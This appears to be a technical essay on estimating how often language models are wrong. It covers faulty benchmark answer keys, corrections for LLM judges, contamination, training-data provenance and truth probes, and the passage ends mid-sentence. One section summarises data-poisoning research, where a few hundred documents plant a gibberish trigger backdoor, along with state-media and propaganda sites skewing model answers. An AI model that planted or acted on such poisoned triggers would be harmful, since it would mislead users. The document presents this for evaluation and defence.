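
|t − d| ≤ e

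If a model disagrees with the answer key on 3% of questions, and the key is wrong on at most 5%, the model's true error rate is between 0 and 8%. It is 0 if the model is right wherever they disagree and the key is right everywhere else. It is 8% if the key is wrong on 5% of questions, the model repeats all of those errors, and it is also wrong on the 3% where they disagree. If the key is wrong on exactly 5%, the lower limit rises to 2%, because the model must then agree with a wrong key on at least 2% of questions.

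Adding more questions hardly narrows this range. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of d is only about 0.5 points, a tenth of the allowance for errors in the key. Having independent experts recheck a random sample of the key would help more. If they find 6 errors in 200 answers, the best estimate of e is 3%, with an upper 95% limit of about 5.8%.

Researchers often save work by rechecking only the questions that models get "wrong". Yue and Vance, at the University of Colorado Boulder, gave 5,406 questions from MMLU to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key. Yue and Vance settled 63 of these disputes with help from an earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, and found that the key was wrong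 in all 63.

That is an impressive record, but the method misses many wrong answer keys. The 12 models unanimously opposed only 34 (40%) of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected among these questions. If unanimous opposition also catches 40% of the errors that MMLU-Redux didn't cover, there would be about 72 of those errors, including the 29 that Yue and Vance found. The total would then be around 157, or 3% of the questions.

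Rechecking only the answers a model appears to get wrong also biases its score upwards, because this can remove errors in the answer key that count against the model but not those that count in its favour.

*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a more balanced check of 612 medical questions. Most were questions that the leading models disagreed on or that all twelve tested models got wrong, but 60 were chosen at random from those all twelve had answered correctly. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, saw neither the models' answers nor the group that each question came from. Of its 136 objections, 125 survived a second reviewer instructed to defend the answer key. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed the ranking.

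Few of these keys were plainly wrong. Among the 445 questions that divided the leading models, 60 objections survived, of which 4 concerned wrong keys and 2 outdated ones. In 39 cases the question was ambiguous or flawed, and in 15 another answer was equally defensible. The formula above doesn't apply to such questions because they have no single correct answer. The figure of 125 out of 612 is also not the error rate of the whole key, since most of the questions were checked because models had trouble with them. The auditor is itself a language model, so it may share some mistakes with the models it helped grade.

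Agreement among models was weaker evidence against the answer key here than in Yue and Vance's check. For 94 of the questions that none of the twelve models had solved, at least eight models agreed on an answer that contradicted the key, but the objection to the key held up in only 59 of those cases.

The quality of answer keys also varies between exams, so the error rate of one key is a poor guide to that of another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports two wrong answers in the key to the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school statistics exam, and none in the keys to two other statistics exams.

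### Humanity's Last Exam

Wrong answer keys are a particular problem in very hard tests. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, because models were scoring above 90% on popular tests. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, people submitted over 70,000 questions, and about 13,000 passed a filter that kept only questions several leading models had failed.

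A question with a wrong answer key almost always passes a filter like this. If 5% of the submissions, or 3,500, had wrong keys and nearly all of them passed, they would make up about 27% of the 13,000 that remained, and the human reviewers would have to catch them.

The reviewers evidently missed some errors. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts recheck all 2,500 questions, with models' solutions as additional evidence. The experts accepted 668 as published, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Repairs could be to the question, the worked solution or the answer, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong answer keys. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or key was faulty.

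The top score on Scale's HLE leaderboard is 54.8%, with an error bar of ±1.94 points. That is almost exactly the sampling error for 2,500 questions, so it doesn't account for errors in the answer key. Using the score as a reference comparison would require an allowance for error several times larger.

Wrong keys also limit a model's measured accuracy. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that always answers correctly will score 90%. Scale Labs mention this "noise ceiling" as a reason for HLE-Rolling, a version that its makers keep correcting. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes another version, HLE-Diamond, as a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Having fewer questions raises the sampling error at 50% accuracy from about ±2 points to ±3.1. That seems worthwhile if the refinement removed even a few points of key error, but a user would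 still need an estimate of how many wrong keys remain.

### A random sample of the real questions

Suppose an archive uses a language model to estimate the years in which people wrote 20,000 undated letters. Historians then date a random sample of 200. If m_i is the model's year for letter i and r_i is the historians' year, the estimated bias is the mean difference

b̂ = Σ (m_i − r_i) / n, with standard error s/√n

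where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If the model's dates are 1.5 years too late on average and s is 6 years, the standard error is 6/√200, or 0.42 years. The archive can subtract 1.5 years from every date, following the rules for corrections given earlier.

This fixes the average over the collection but does little for any one letter, because the model may date one letter ten years too late every time and another five years too early. After the correction, a single letter's date still has a standard uncertainty of about 6 years, and labelling 2,000 letters instead of 200 wouldn't change that. A random sample can show how large the errors in a group of beliefs tend to be, but not which beliefs have the large ones.

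For answers that are simply right or wrong, the estimate is the share of wrong answers in the sample, p̂ = k/n. Its usual standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is zero when the sample contains no errors, which is clearly too optimistic. An exact limit avoids the problem. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

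p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and statisticians call it the rule of three. No errors in 300 questions means an error rate below about 1%. If there are some errors, the limit is the value of p at which k or fewer errors would occur 5% of the time. These are the upper limits for several results:

| Questions in the sample | No errors | 1 error | 3 errors | 10 errors |
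|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% | 16.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.7% |

The 300 questions have to be separate random draws. Asking the car wash question 300 times counts as one draw, no matter how consistent the model's answers are.

Missing labels can matter more than the width of the interval. In the 63 disputes that Yue and Vance settled, the key was never right. If these were a random sample of such disputes, the chance that the key is right would be below about 5% by the rule of three. But Yue and Vance left six other disputes unsettled, perhaps because those were the hardest. If the key was right in all six, it was right in 9% of all 69 disputes.

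### Why unanimous answers need their own error rate

Suppose a model gives unanimous answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 60 of them wrong. On the other 400 its answers vary, and its most common answer is wrong 200 times. The overall error rate is 26%, but the rate among unanimous answers, the only ones that count as beliefs here, is 10%. The overall rate therefore overstates the chance that a belief is wrong, but 10% is still too high to assume that unanimous answers are nearly always right.

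In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) measured how often unanimous answers are wrong in a medical question-answering system that draws eight answers to each question from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. On MedQA exam questions, all eight answers agreed from the start in 746 cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 100 of them (13.4%, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 16%). On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

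Wang and colleagues wanted the system to answer only where they could guarantee an error rate of at most 15%. Finding 100 errors in 746 doesn't guarantee this, since a true rate of 15% would produce 100 or fewer errors about 12% of the time. So they looked for a more reliable subset of the unanimous answers. They had the system search for documents against its own answer, then asked it again. Wrong answers changed 14 to 26.5% of the time and right ones 3.3 to 5.5%. They combined this test with a measure of whether the eight explanations supported each other, and tried various cut-offs on labelled questions. For each cut-off, they calculated the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were 15%, and they required stronger evidence the more cut-offs they tried. On average, the system then answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9% of those wrong.

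This procedure still uses labels to establish the error rate, and the extra signals only help choose a better group of answers. Wang and colleagues prove their guarantee only for questions from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The unanimous answers were much worse on expert-level questions, so a hospital shouldn't rely on a guarantee based on exam questions when its doctors ask harder ones.

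### Correcting an imperfect judge

Experts are expensive, so evaluators often have a second language model grade the answers. The share of answers that this judge marks as wrong is a biased estimate of the true error rate, because the judge makes mistakes too. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Let θ be the true error rate and p the share of answers that the judge marks as wrong. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the chance that it flags a wrong answer, and its specificity, q₀, is the chance that it passes a right one. Then

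p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

If the judge flags 10% of the answers as wrong, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the true error rate is 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 59 are wrong, and the judge flags 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 941 correct answers, so nearly half of its flags are false alarms.

When errors are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. It would be 7.0% if the specificity were 0.96 instead of 0.95, and zero if it were 0.90. An estimate of the specificity from 200 right answers would be uncertain by about 1.5 points, which alone would give the 5.9% a standard uncertainty of 1.7 points.

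*Comparing large language models for supervised analysis of students' lab notes*, the late-2024 physics-education study mentioned earlier, is an early attempt to state a systematic uncertainty for such results. It compares three classifiers, from a simple word-based one to Llama 3 8B, that estimate how often students use two experimental skills. Each estimate has separate error bars for statistical and systematic uncertainty. The systematic one comes from the formula above, with error rates from the 1,242 held-out sentences. In the GUM's terms it is a correction, so it should have its own uncertainty. One of the skills appears in roughly 5 to 10% of sentences, so the held-out set would contain only about 60 to 125 examples of it. With that few examples, a classifier sensitivity of 85% would have a standard error of three to five percentage points.

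After the correction, the three classifiers still disagreed by more than their stated uncertainties. For one lab session, the corrections implied that all three had undercounted. *Comparing large language models for supervised analysis of students' lab notes* suggests this is because the correction uses the same sensitivity and specificity for every session, while the real values probably differ between sessions. The study therefore recommends relying on trends more than on absolute values, which makes sense if the bias is roughly constant over time.

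### Prediction-powered inference

A second way to combine a few expert labels with many cheap grades is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It works like this:

1. Have the judge grade a large random sample of N answers, and calculate the share it marks as wrong.
2. Draw a further random sample of n answers. Have both the experts and the judge grade them.
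3. On this second sample, subtract the judge's error rate from the experts' error rate. The difference estimates the judge's bias, with the sign reversed.
4. Add the difference to the judge's result from step 1.
5. Calculate the standard error as √(s_J²/N + s_D²/n), where s_J is the standard deviation of the judge's grades (1 for wrong and 0 for right) and s_D is that of the differences between the experts' grades and the judge's.

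Suppose the judge grades 10,000 answers and marks 10% as wrong. The experts and the judge both grade another 400. The experts find 24 errors (6%), and the judge marks 38 answers as wrong (9.5%), including 22 of the experts' 24. The correction is 6 − 9.5 = −3.5 points, so the estimated error rate is 10 − 3.5 = 6.5%. Its standard error is 1.09 points, only slightly less than the 1.19 points from the 400 expert labels alone. If the judge had disagreed with the experts on only 4 answers instead of 18, the standard error would have been about 0.6 points.

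A refinement called PPI++ gets more from the same data by choosing how much weight to give the judge:

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(p̂_N − p̂_n)

Here Ȳ is the experts' error rate, and p̂_N and p̂_n are the judge's error rates on the large and small samples. The estimator is ordinary PPI when λ = 1 and ignores the judge when λ = 0. In the example, the best λ is about 0.55, which gives an estimate of 6.3% with a standard error of 0.86 percentage points. Reaching that standard error with expert labels alone would take about 770 of them.

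The random draw in step 2 is essential. If the experts label only the answers that look suspicious, the difference in step 3 no longer estimates the judge's bias on the rest.

### When the correction makes things worse

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested these corrections on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two judges graded the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the answer key showed which model was really better. In biology, Gemma was ahead by 4.8 percentage points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

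| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's grades, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set of judge error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The first two methods picked the wrong model with high confidence, and the correction made the error worse. This happened because the Rogan-Gladen formula divides by q₁ + q₀ − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any mistake in the assumed error rates roughly tenfold, and the assumption that the judge is equally good on both models was badly wrong.

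Even PPI++, which got the direction right, overestimated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value. With a judge this poor, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled answers, so the error may come from an unrepresentative set of labels.

The judge was better in mathematics, where J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, and the two models were nearly tied. Gemma trailed by 4.6 points in the uncorrected grades, by 8.9 after a Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates, and by 0.9 in the PPI++ estimate, whose interval included the true difference. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a correction, and making weaker claims when J is low.

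Human judges also make errors. In the lab-notes study, treating one human coder as the reference and another as the classifier gives a J of about 0.78 for one skill and 0.72 for the other. Expert labels like these have their own e, and neither correction can remove the experts' errors.

### Contamination

A test underestimates a model's error rate if its questions and answers were in the model's training data. Suppose a fifth of the questions leaked, and the model gets all of those right but 15% of the others wrong. Its measured error rate is then 12%, below the 15% rate on questions that didn't leak.

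Errors in the answer key can reveal this kind of problem. If a model disagrees with the key less often than the key is wrong, the model must be repeating some of the key's mistakes. It may have memorised the key or learned the same mistakes from another source.

HLE's makers guard against leaks in two ways. They looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search engine, checked them by hand and removed those with answers that were easy to find online. They also keep a private set of questions to measure how much models have adapted to the public ones, though Scale Labs don't currently publish scores on it. A small private set can detect only large leaks. With 500 private questions and an accuracy near 50%, the difference between the public and private scores has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a leak would have to raise the public score by nearly 5 points to stand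 out.

New questions are a better defence. Artificial Analysis note that LiveCodeBench, for example, continually collects new problems from programming contests. But the test then changes over time. HLE-Rolling replaced some easy questions with harder ones in September 2026, so a lower score on the new version needn't mean a worse model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked at two cases where models had scores on both an old and a new test. One case had seven models and the other had six, but Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch in the scale between such tests would take roughly 23 to 31 models.

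### Questions unlike the sample

Costa also distinguishes a model's score on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy over a wider population of questions. An HLE score is the first kind. HLE's makers kept only questions that models had failed, so a 45% error rate on HLE is a poor guide to how often a model's ordinary answers are wrong.

If the labelled questions differ from the target questions in a known way, reweighting the results can improve the estimated error rate. Suppose a model gets 4% of questions about common diseases wrong and 20% of those about rare ones. On a test where 10% of the questions concern rare diseases, its error rate is 5.6%. In a specialist clinic where half do, it would be 12%. This calculation assumes that, for each kind of disease, the model is as reliable on the clinic's questions as on the test's. The evaluator can't check this from the test's labels, so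 they need to add a further allowance for error based on judgement.

One remedy is to label a few of the clinic's own questions. If the model answered all of a random 50 correctly, the clinic could put the error rate below about 6% without assuming anything about the test. If the model got 10 of the 50 wrong, the 12% estimate would probably be too low.

### Questions without an answer yet

Experts can't label every question, and the ones they leave out are rarely a random selection. An evaluator can still calculate the best and worst cases. In HLE-Verified, 689 of the 2,500 questions (28%) remain unsettled. If a model gets 30% of the other questions wrong, its error rate over all 2,500 is 22% if it gets every unsettled question right and 49% if it gets every one wrong. Dropping the unsettled questions and reporting 30% assumes that the model does equally well on them, which seems optimistic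 given that experts couldn't settle them.

For a question that nobody can answer, there is no label at all. Sometimes, though, the answer arrives later. A census counts a town's population on a certain day, but the result may come out a year afterwards. If a model's training ended in between, the true value already existed and the model can't have memorised the published figure. The procedure is simple:

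1. Collect questions that are open when the model's training ends.
2. Record the model's answers, with web search switched off.
3. Wait for independent sources to settle the questions.
4. Calculate the error rate or mean difference, as with any other labelled sample.

Suppose 120 questions are settled this way and the model was wrong on 30 of them. Its error rate is 25%, with a 95% interval of about 18 to 33%. If the questions were open when the model answered, this is much better evidence about its beliefs on open questions than a score on textbook problems.

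Results on questions that have since been settled are still indirect evidence about those that remain open. Questions settled within a year are probably easier, or at least easier to check. By the time enough have been settled, the developer may also have replaced the model. Some open questions concern future events, such as an election. If a model predicts that the favourite will win and the favourite loses, the model hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because favourites sometimes lose. For such questions the model should give probabilities, and the evaluator can then check whether events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

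## Provenance checks on training data and model lineage

An evaluator can run a provenance check even when nobody can supply a correct answer. One of the best-documented cases concerns "vegetative electron microscopy", a phrase that sounds scientific but means nothing. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two papers from the 1950s. Scanning software had read across two columns and joined words that didn't belong together. The phrase later appeared in some Iranian papers, apparently because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

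Snoswell and colleagues then gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The older models GPT-2 and BERT didn't produce it. The most likely source, based on public information about each model's training data, was Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, but this is an inference because the developers keep their exact data secret. The test also doesn't show that these models would call the technique real if asked, since completing a passage is different from answering a question.

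### Traceability in metrology

Metrologists have a stricter standard for provenance. In the JCGM's official vocabulary, *metrological traceability* requires "a documented unbroken chain of calibrations" from the result back to a reference, with each calibration contributing to the uncertainty. Suppose a shop checks its scale with a weight that has a standard uncertainty of 50 mg. A laboratory calibrated that weight against one with an uncertainty of 10 mg, which was calibrated against a national standard with an uncertainty of 1 mg. The chain's combined uncertainty, the root sum of squares, is 51 mg.

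A training corpus has no such chain. A blog post about metals doesn't state the uncertainty of the figure it gives, and its author may have copied that figure from another blog without mentioning it. Training then mixes the post with billions of other documents, some of which contradict it, and no one knows how much each contributed to the model's answer. Listing Wikipedia among the model's sources doesn't help much. *Metrological Traceability* (Possolo, Bruce and Watters), which sets out NIST's policy, states that even using an instrument NIST calibrated doesn't make a result traceable unless the laboratory documents the rest of the chain.

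JCGM notes that people sometimes use "traceability" loosely to mean the history of an item, such as a document or a sample. A provenance check on a language model can establish only this kind of history, so the evaluator has to estimate any uncertainty from what they know about the source.

### Searching the training text

The most direct check is to look for the answer in the training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for three OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all their training data. The tool works in five steps:

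1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training text.
2. Keep the stretches made of the rarest combinations of words, because common phrases match by accident.
3. Retrieve up to ten passages that contain each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many important words they share with the question and the answer.

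The training data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, but a search takes only about 4.5 seconds. The tool uses an index of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. The tool can so look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary, repeatedly halving the list until it finds the right position, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions.

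Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer, or as evidence that the answer is true. Blogs with the mistake about aluminium could have caused a model's error, but any corpus of this size also contains many false statements that the model doesn't repeat. It is more informative to count the documents that give each version of a claim, and to check whether the model tends to repeat the more common version on similar questions.

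Developers of most commercial models don't let outsiders search the training data. An outsider can instead test for memorisation by giving a model the first half of a distinctive passage and checking whether it produces the second half. Success suggests that the passage was in the training data, but failure is weak evidence that it wasn't, since models memorise only a small part of what they train on.

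### Influence functions

A document can affect an answer without sharing any phrase with it. Influence functions estimate how much an answer would change if one removed a document from the training data and trained the model again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trace the idea to Hampel's work in robust statistics in 1974. Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. The influence of a document z on an answer z′ is

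I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. The gradient ∇L describes how the loss would change if one adjusted each of the model's parameters slightly. H, known as the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, and it accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data holds the parameters in place. A document scores high if learning from it moves the parameters in a direction that also makes the answer more likely.

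For a model with a billion parameters, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether three such approximations find the right documents. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that support certain facts. For "Paris is the capital of France", the removed sentences included every one that mentions both Paris and France. For the facts that only the first model had learned, they then checked which training sentences each approximation ranked highest. Even with the best approximation, sentences that mention both names made up only 26% of the top ten. With the approximation that was most consistent across their tests, two-thirds of the top-ranked sentences mentioned just one of the names.

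This needn't mean that the scores are wrong, because a model may learn partly from how often "Paris" appears in its training data. But an evaluator who assumes that the top-ranked document is the source of a belief will often be mistaken. For now, influence functions seem most useful for suggesting candidate documents, which an evaluator can then test by retraining the model without them. Retraining takes a lot of computing; in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, it took about 5,700 GPU hours.

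*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make. Reporting results from several methods would make this harder.

### The age of the data and the age of the belief

Facts change, so an evaluator also needs to know when the training data end. Developers usually state a date, but Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) show in *LLMLagBench* that it can mislead. They asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as the date of an actor's death, and looked for dates after which the answers suddenly got worse. GPT-OSS-120B's answers got worse in September 2023, although OpenAI gave July 2024 as the end of its data, and the cutoff in the model's own answer was September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4's answers got worse in February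 2023 and again in December 2024, close to the official date of January 2025.

A drop can also occur because a model refuses to answer questions about recent events, so the measured date isn't exact. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the only firm limit is the date of the model's release.

A model's beliefs can also be much older than its latest training data. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested 67 models and found at least 20 that could usually name the new province for an old address if the question mentioned the reform. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a recent date to the question raised this to as much as 100%. The training data of these models clearly included the new provinces, but most of the models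 still gave the old ones by default.

For the growing town in the earlier example, the age of the data implied that the model's population figure was 1,500 to 4,500 too low. If the model is repeating a census from six years ago, its figure is about 6,000 to 19,000 too low, a range that doesn't overlap with the first. An evaluator should therefore try to find out which year the model's figure comes from, for example by comparing it with each past census.

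### Models trained on other models' outputs

Some of a model's beliefs may come from another model. Developers often train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", which is known as distillation. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that it is hard to tell from a model alone whether this happened, but easier if an earlier version of the same model is available:

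1. Collect answers from each candidate teacher.
2. Measure how likely each answer is under the earlier and the later version of the student.
3. For each teacher, calculate the average increase in log probability.
4. Name the teacher with the largest increase, but only if the difference is statistically significant and a second set of prompts gives the same result.

The last step guards against coincidence, which is a serious problem because the histories of modern models overlap so much. Some methods lack this safeguard. The one described in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compares sentence patterns and always names one of the candidates as the teacher, even if none of them was.

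Student models can pick up features that nobody meant to teach them. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the teacher's text contained a watermark, a slight statistical preference for certain words. After students trained on 40,000 of these texts, a detector found the watermark in their output about 80% of the time, compared with about 1% for students of a teacher without a watermark. Factual errors probably sometimes pass from teacher to student in the same way, but this experiment didn't test that.

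Identifying a model's teacher shows an evaluator which errors to test for, but not how large they are. It is also a reason not to count agreement between teacher and student as independent evidence.

### Documents that install an error

A source can have a lasting effect on what a model says even if it is a tiny share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added a few documents designed to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

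A trigger phrase is an unusually easy target because no other documents compete with it. A false claim about a well-known fact has to outweigh many true statements, so it would probably need far more documents, though obscure topics seem more vulnerable.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used false claims from real social media posts and no trigger. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires, and 183 people had faced legal action. Models trained further on these posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Some models repeated the false story without the false number, so a search for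 "183" could miss the source of the error.

The result varied a lot between the three training runs, with 5, 2 and 8 false answers out of 12. The posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens, about 11,000 times the share in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. These results are good evidence that false posts can cause an error, but poor evidence of how often they do in ordinary training.

The most complete trace so far concerns Chinese state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues combined several of the methods above. They searched a large open training set and found that 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, closely matched news that the state had scripted or curated. Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from such news 3 to 10% of the time. When they trained Llama 2 13B on 6,400 scripted articles,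 nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect in the same direction.

Waight and colleagues report that only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so checking web addresses would have missed most of them. Their evidence supports a cause and a direction for the error but doesn't give its size, because there is no agreed figure for how favourable an accurate answer should be.

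Some groups now build websites to influence chatbots. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The company planned imitations of Wikipedia, and one project for Germany was to have about 200,000 pages. At least three of the sites went online before the hosting provider blocked them. The documents are evidence of intent, but they don't show that any model learned from the pages.

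Web search gives such sites a quicker route into a model's answers. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Each model gave 128 answers, and about 70% of them repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. Like NewsGuard's rates, this one depends heavily on the auditor's choice of topics. An evaluator can check whether a false claim came from search results or training data by asking again with web search switched off. If the claim disappears, it came from the search results and may stop appearing once the pages are gone.

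### When a search finds nothing

Failing to find a bad source is much weaker evidence than finding one, because exact matching misses paraphrases and can miss a source after even small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source of a code snippet first after someone renamed the variables.

An error may also have no single source in the training data. The Wikipedia model in the experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues got about 660 of the tested facts right. The second model, trained without the supporting sentences, got 261 of these wrong but still got the other 400 or so right. Some supporting sentences may have escaped the filter, and some answers may have been good guesses. Still, models evidently learn many facts from indirect evidence, and they could learn errors that way too.

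Suppose a belief has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a search of the training text finds a bad source for 40% of wrong beliefs and for no right ones. If the search finds nothing, the chance of error falls to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.90), or 6.3%. If only a quarter of the text is searchable and the success rate drops to 10%, the chance of error falls only to 9.1%.

### From a traced source to a half-width

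Suppose a model always gives the thermal conductivity of an alloy as 50.0 units. The same value appears in a 1970 handbook that was part of the training data. According to a later notice, the handbook's method gave readings that were too high by 2 to 6% of the stated value. The evaluator now has the error's cause (the old handbook), direction (too high) and size (1 to 3 units).

The middle of that range is 2, so the corrected value is 48.0. The half-width is 1, which gives a standard uncertainty of 1/√3, or 0.58, under the rectangular rule. If the original measurements also had a random error of 0.5, the combined uncertainty is √(0.58² + 0.5²) = 0.76, and the interval for k = 2 is 48.0 ± 1.5. If the evaluator had learned from the notice only that the old values were too high, they would have no basis for a half-width.

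With a closed model, the trace is less certain. Suppose the evaluator can't find the old handbook's entry for this alloy, but has both old and corrected values for 50 others. The model gives the old value for 40 of them and the corrected value for 10. If this alloy is like the others, there is an 80% chance that the answer is 1 to 3 units too high and a 20% chance that this error is absent. The average error is then 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units, and its variance is

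u² = 0.8 × (1/3 + 2²) − 1.6² = 0.91

so u is 0.95. Including the random error raises it to 1.08, and the result is 48.4 ± 2.2. A simpler choice is to allow any error from 0 to 3, with a correction of 1.5 and a half-width of 1.5.

Both choices assume that the model copied from one of the two tables. All 50 test answers matched one or the other, so by the rule of three, the chance that this answer came from elsewhere is below about 6%.

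## Probing a model's internal states

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity while it processes a sentence to predict whether the sentence is true. If probes could reliably distinguish true sentences from false ones, they would expose errors that a model makes consistently, even on questions that no expert has answered. Anyone who can download a model can record its internal activity and train a probe, but for closed models, usually only the developer can.

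### How to build a truth probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the activations at the end of a statement can reflect all of it. The usual procedure is:

1. Collect statements with known truth values, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false).
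2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at its last token in one chosen layer.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label, true or false, from the activations.
4. Test the classifier on a topic that was not in its training set.

Most probes are linear. If h is the list of activations, the output is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + c)))

where fitting sets the weights w and the constant c so that p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.

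In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used LLaMA 30B, a 2023 Meta model, to repeat an experiment by Azaria and Mitchell. They trained small neural networks as probes on six topics and tested them on a seventh. With activations from the fourth-last layer, accuracy ranged from 73% for statements about animals to 97% for statements about capitals. The 97% figure overstates how well the probes generalize to new topics, because the training set included many similar statements about cities.

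These probes are supervised, meaning that they learn from labels. Burns and colleagues introduced an unsupervised alternative in 2022, called contrast-consistent search. It uses pairs of statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", without labelling either. If the probe's outputs for a pair are p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises the average of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two outputs to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. This would be useful for questions without known answers, but nothing in the formula refers to the truth. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on simple statements and their negations, accuracy was between 50 and 57%. Most of the probes had learned to detect the word "not". In one layer, the average output was 0.99 for plain statements and 0.01 for negated ones, although only about half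 of each were true.

Disguising the negations better might fix that, but other properties also satisfy the formula. For example, the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it isn't both, equals 1. Consistency therefore isn't enough to identify truth, just as consistent answers aren't enough to show that a belief is correct.

### Why a sincere error should look true

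There is a simple argument that probes will miss the errors that matter here:

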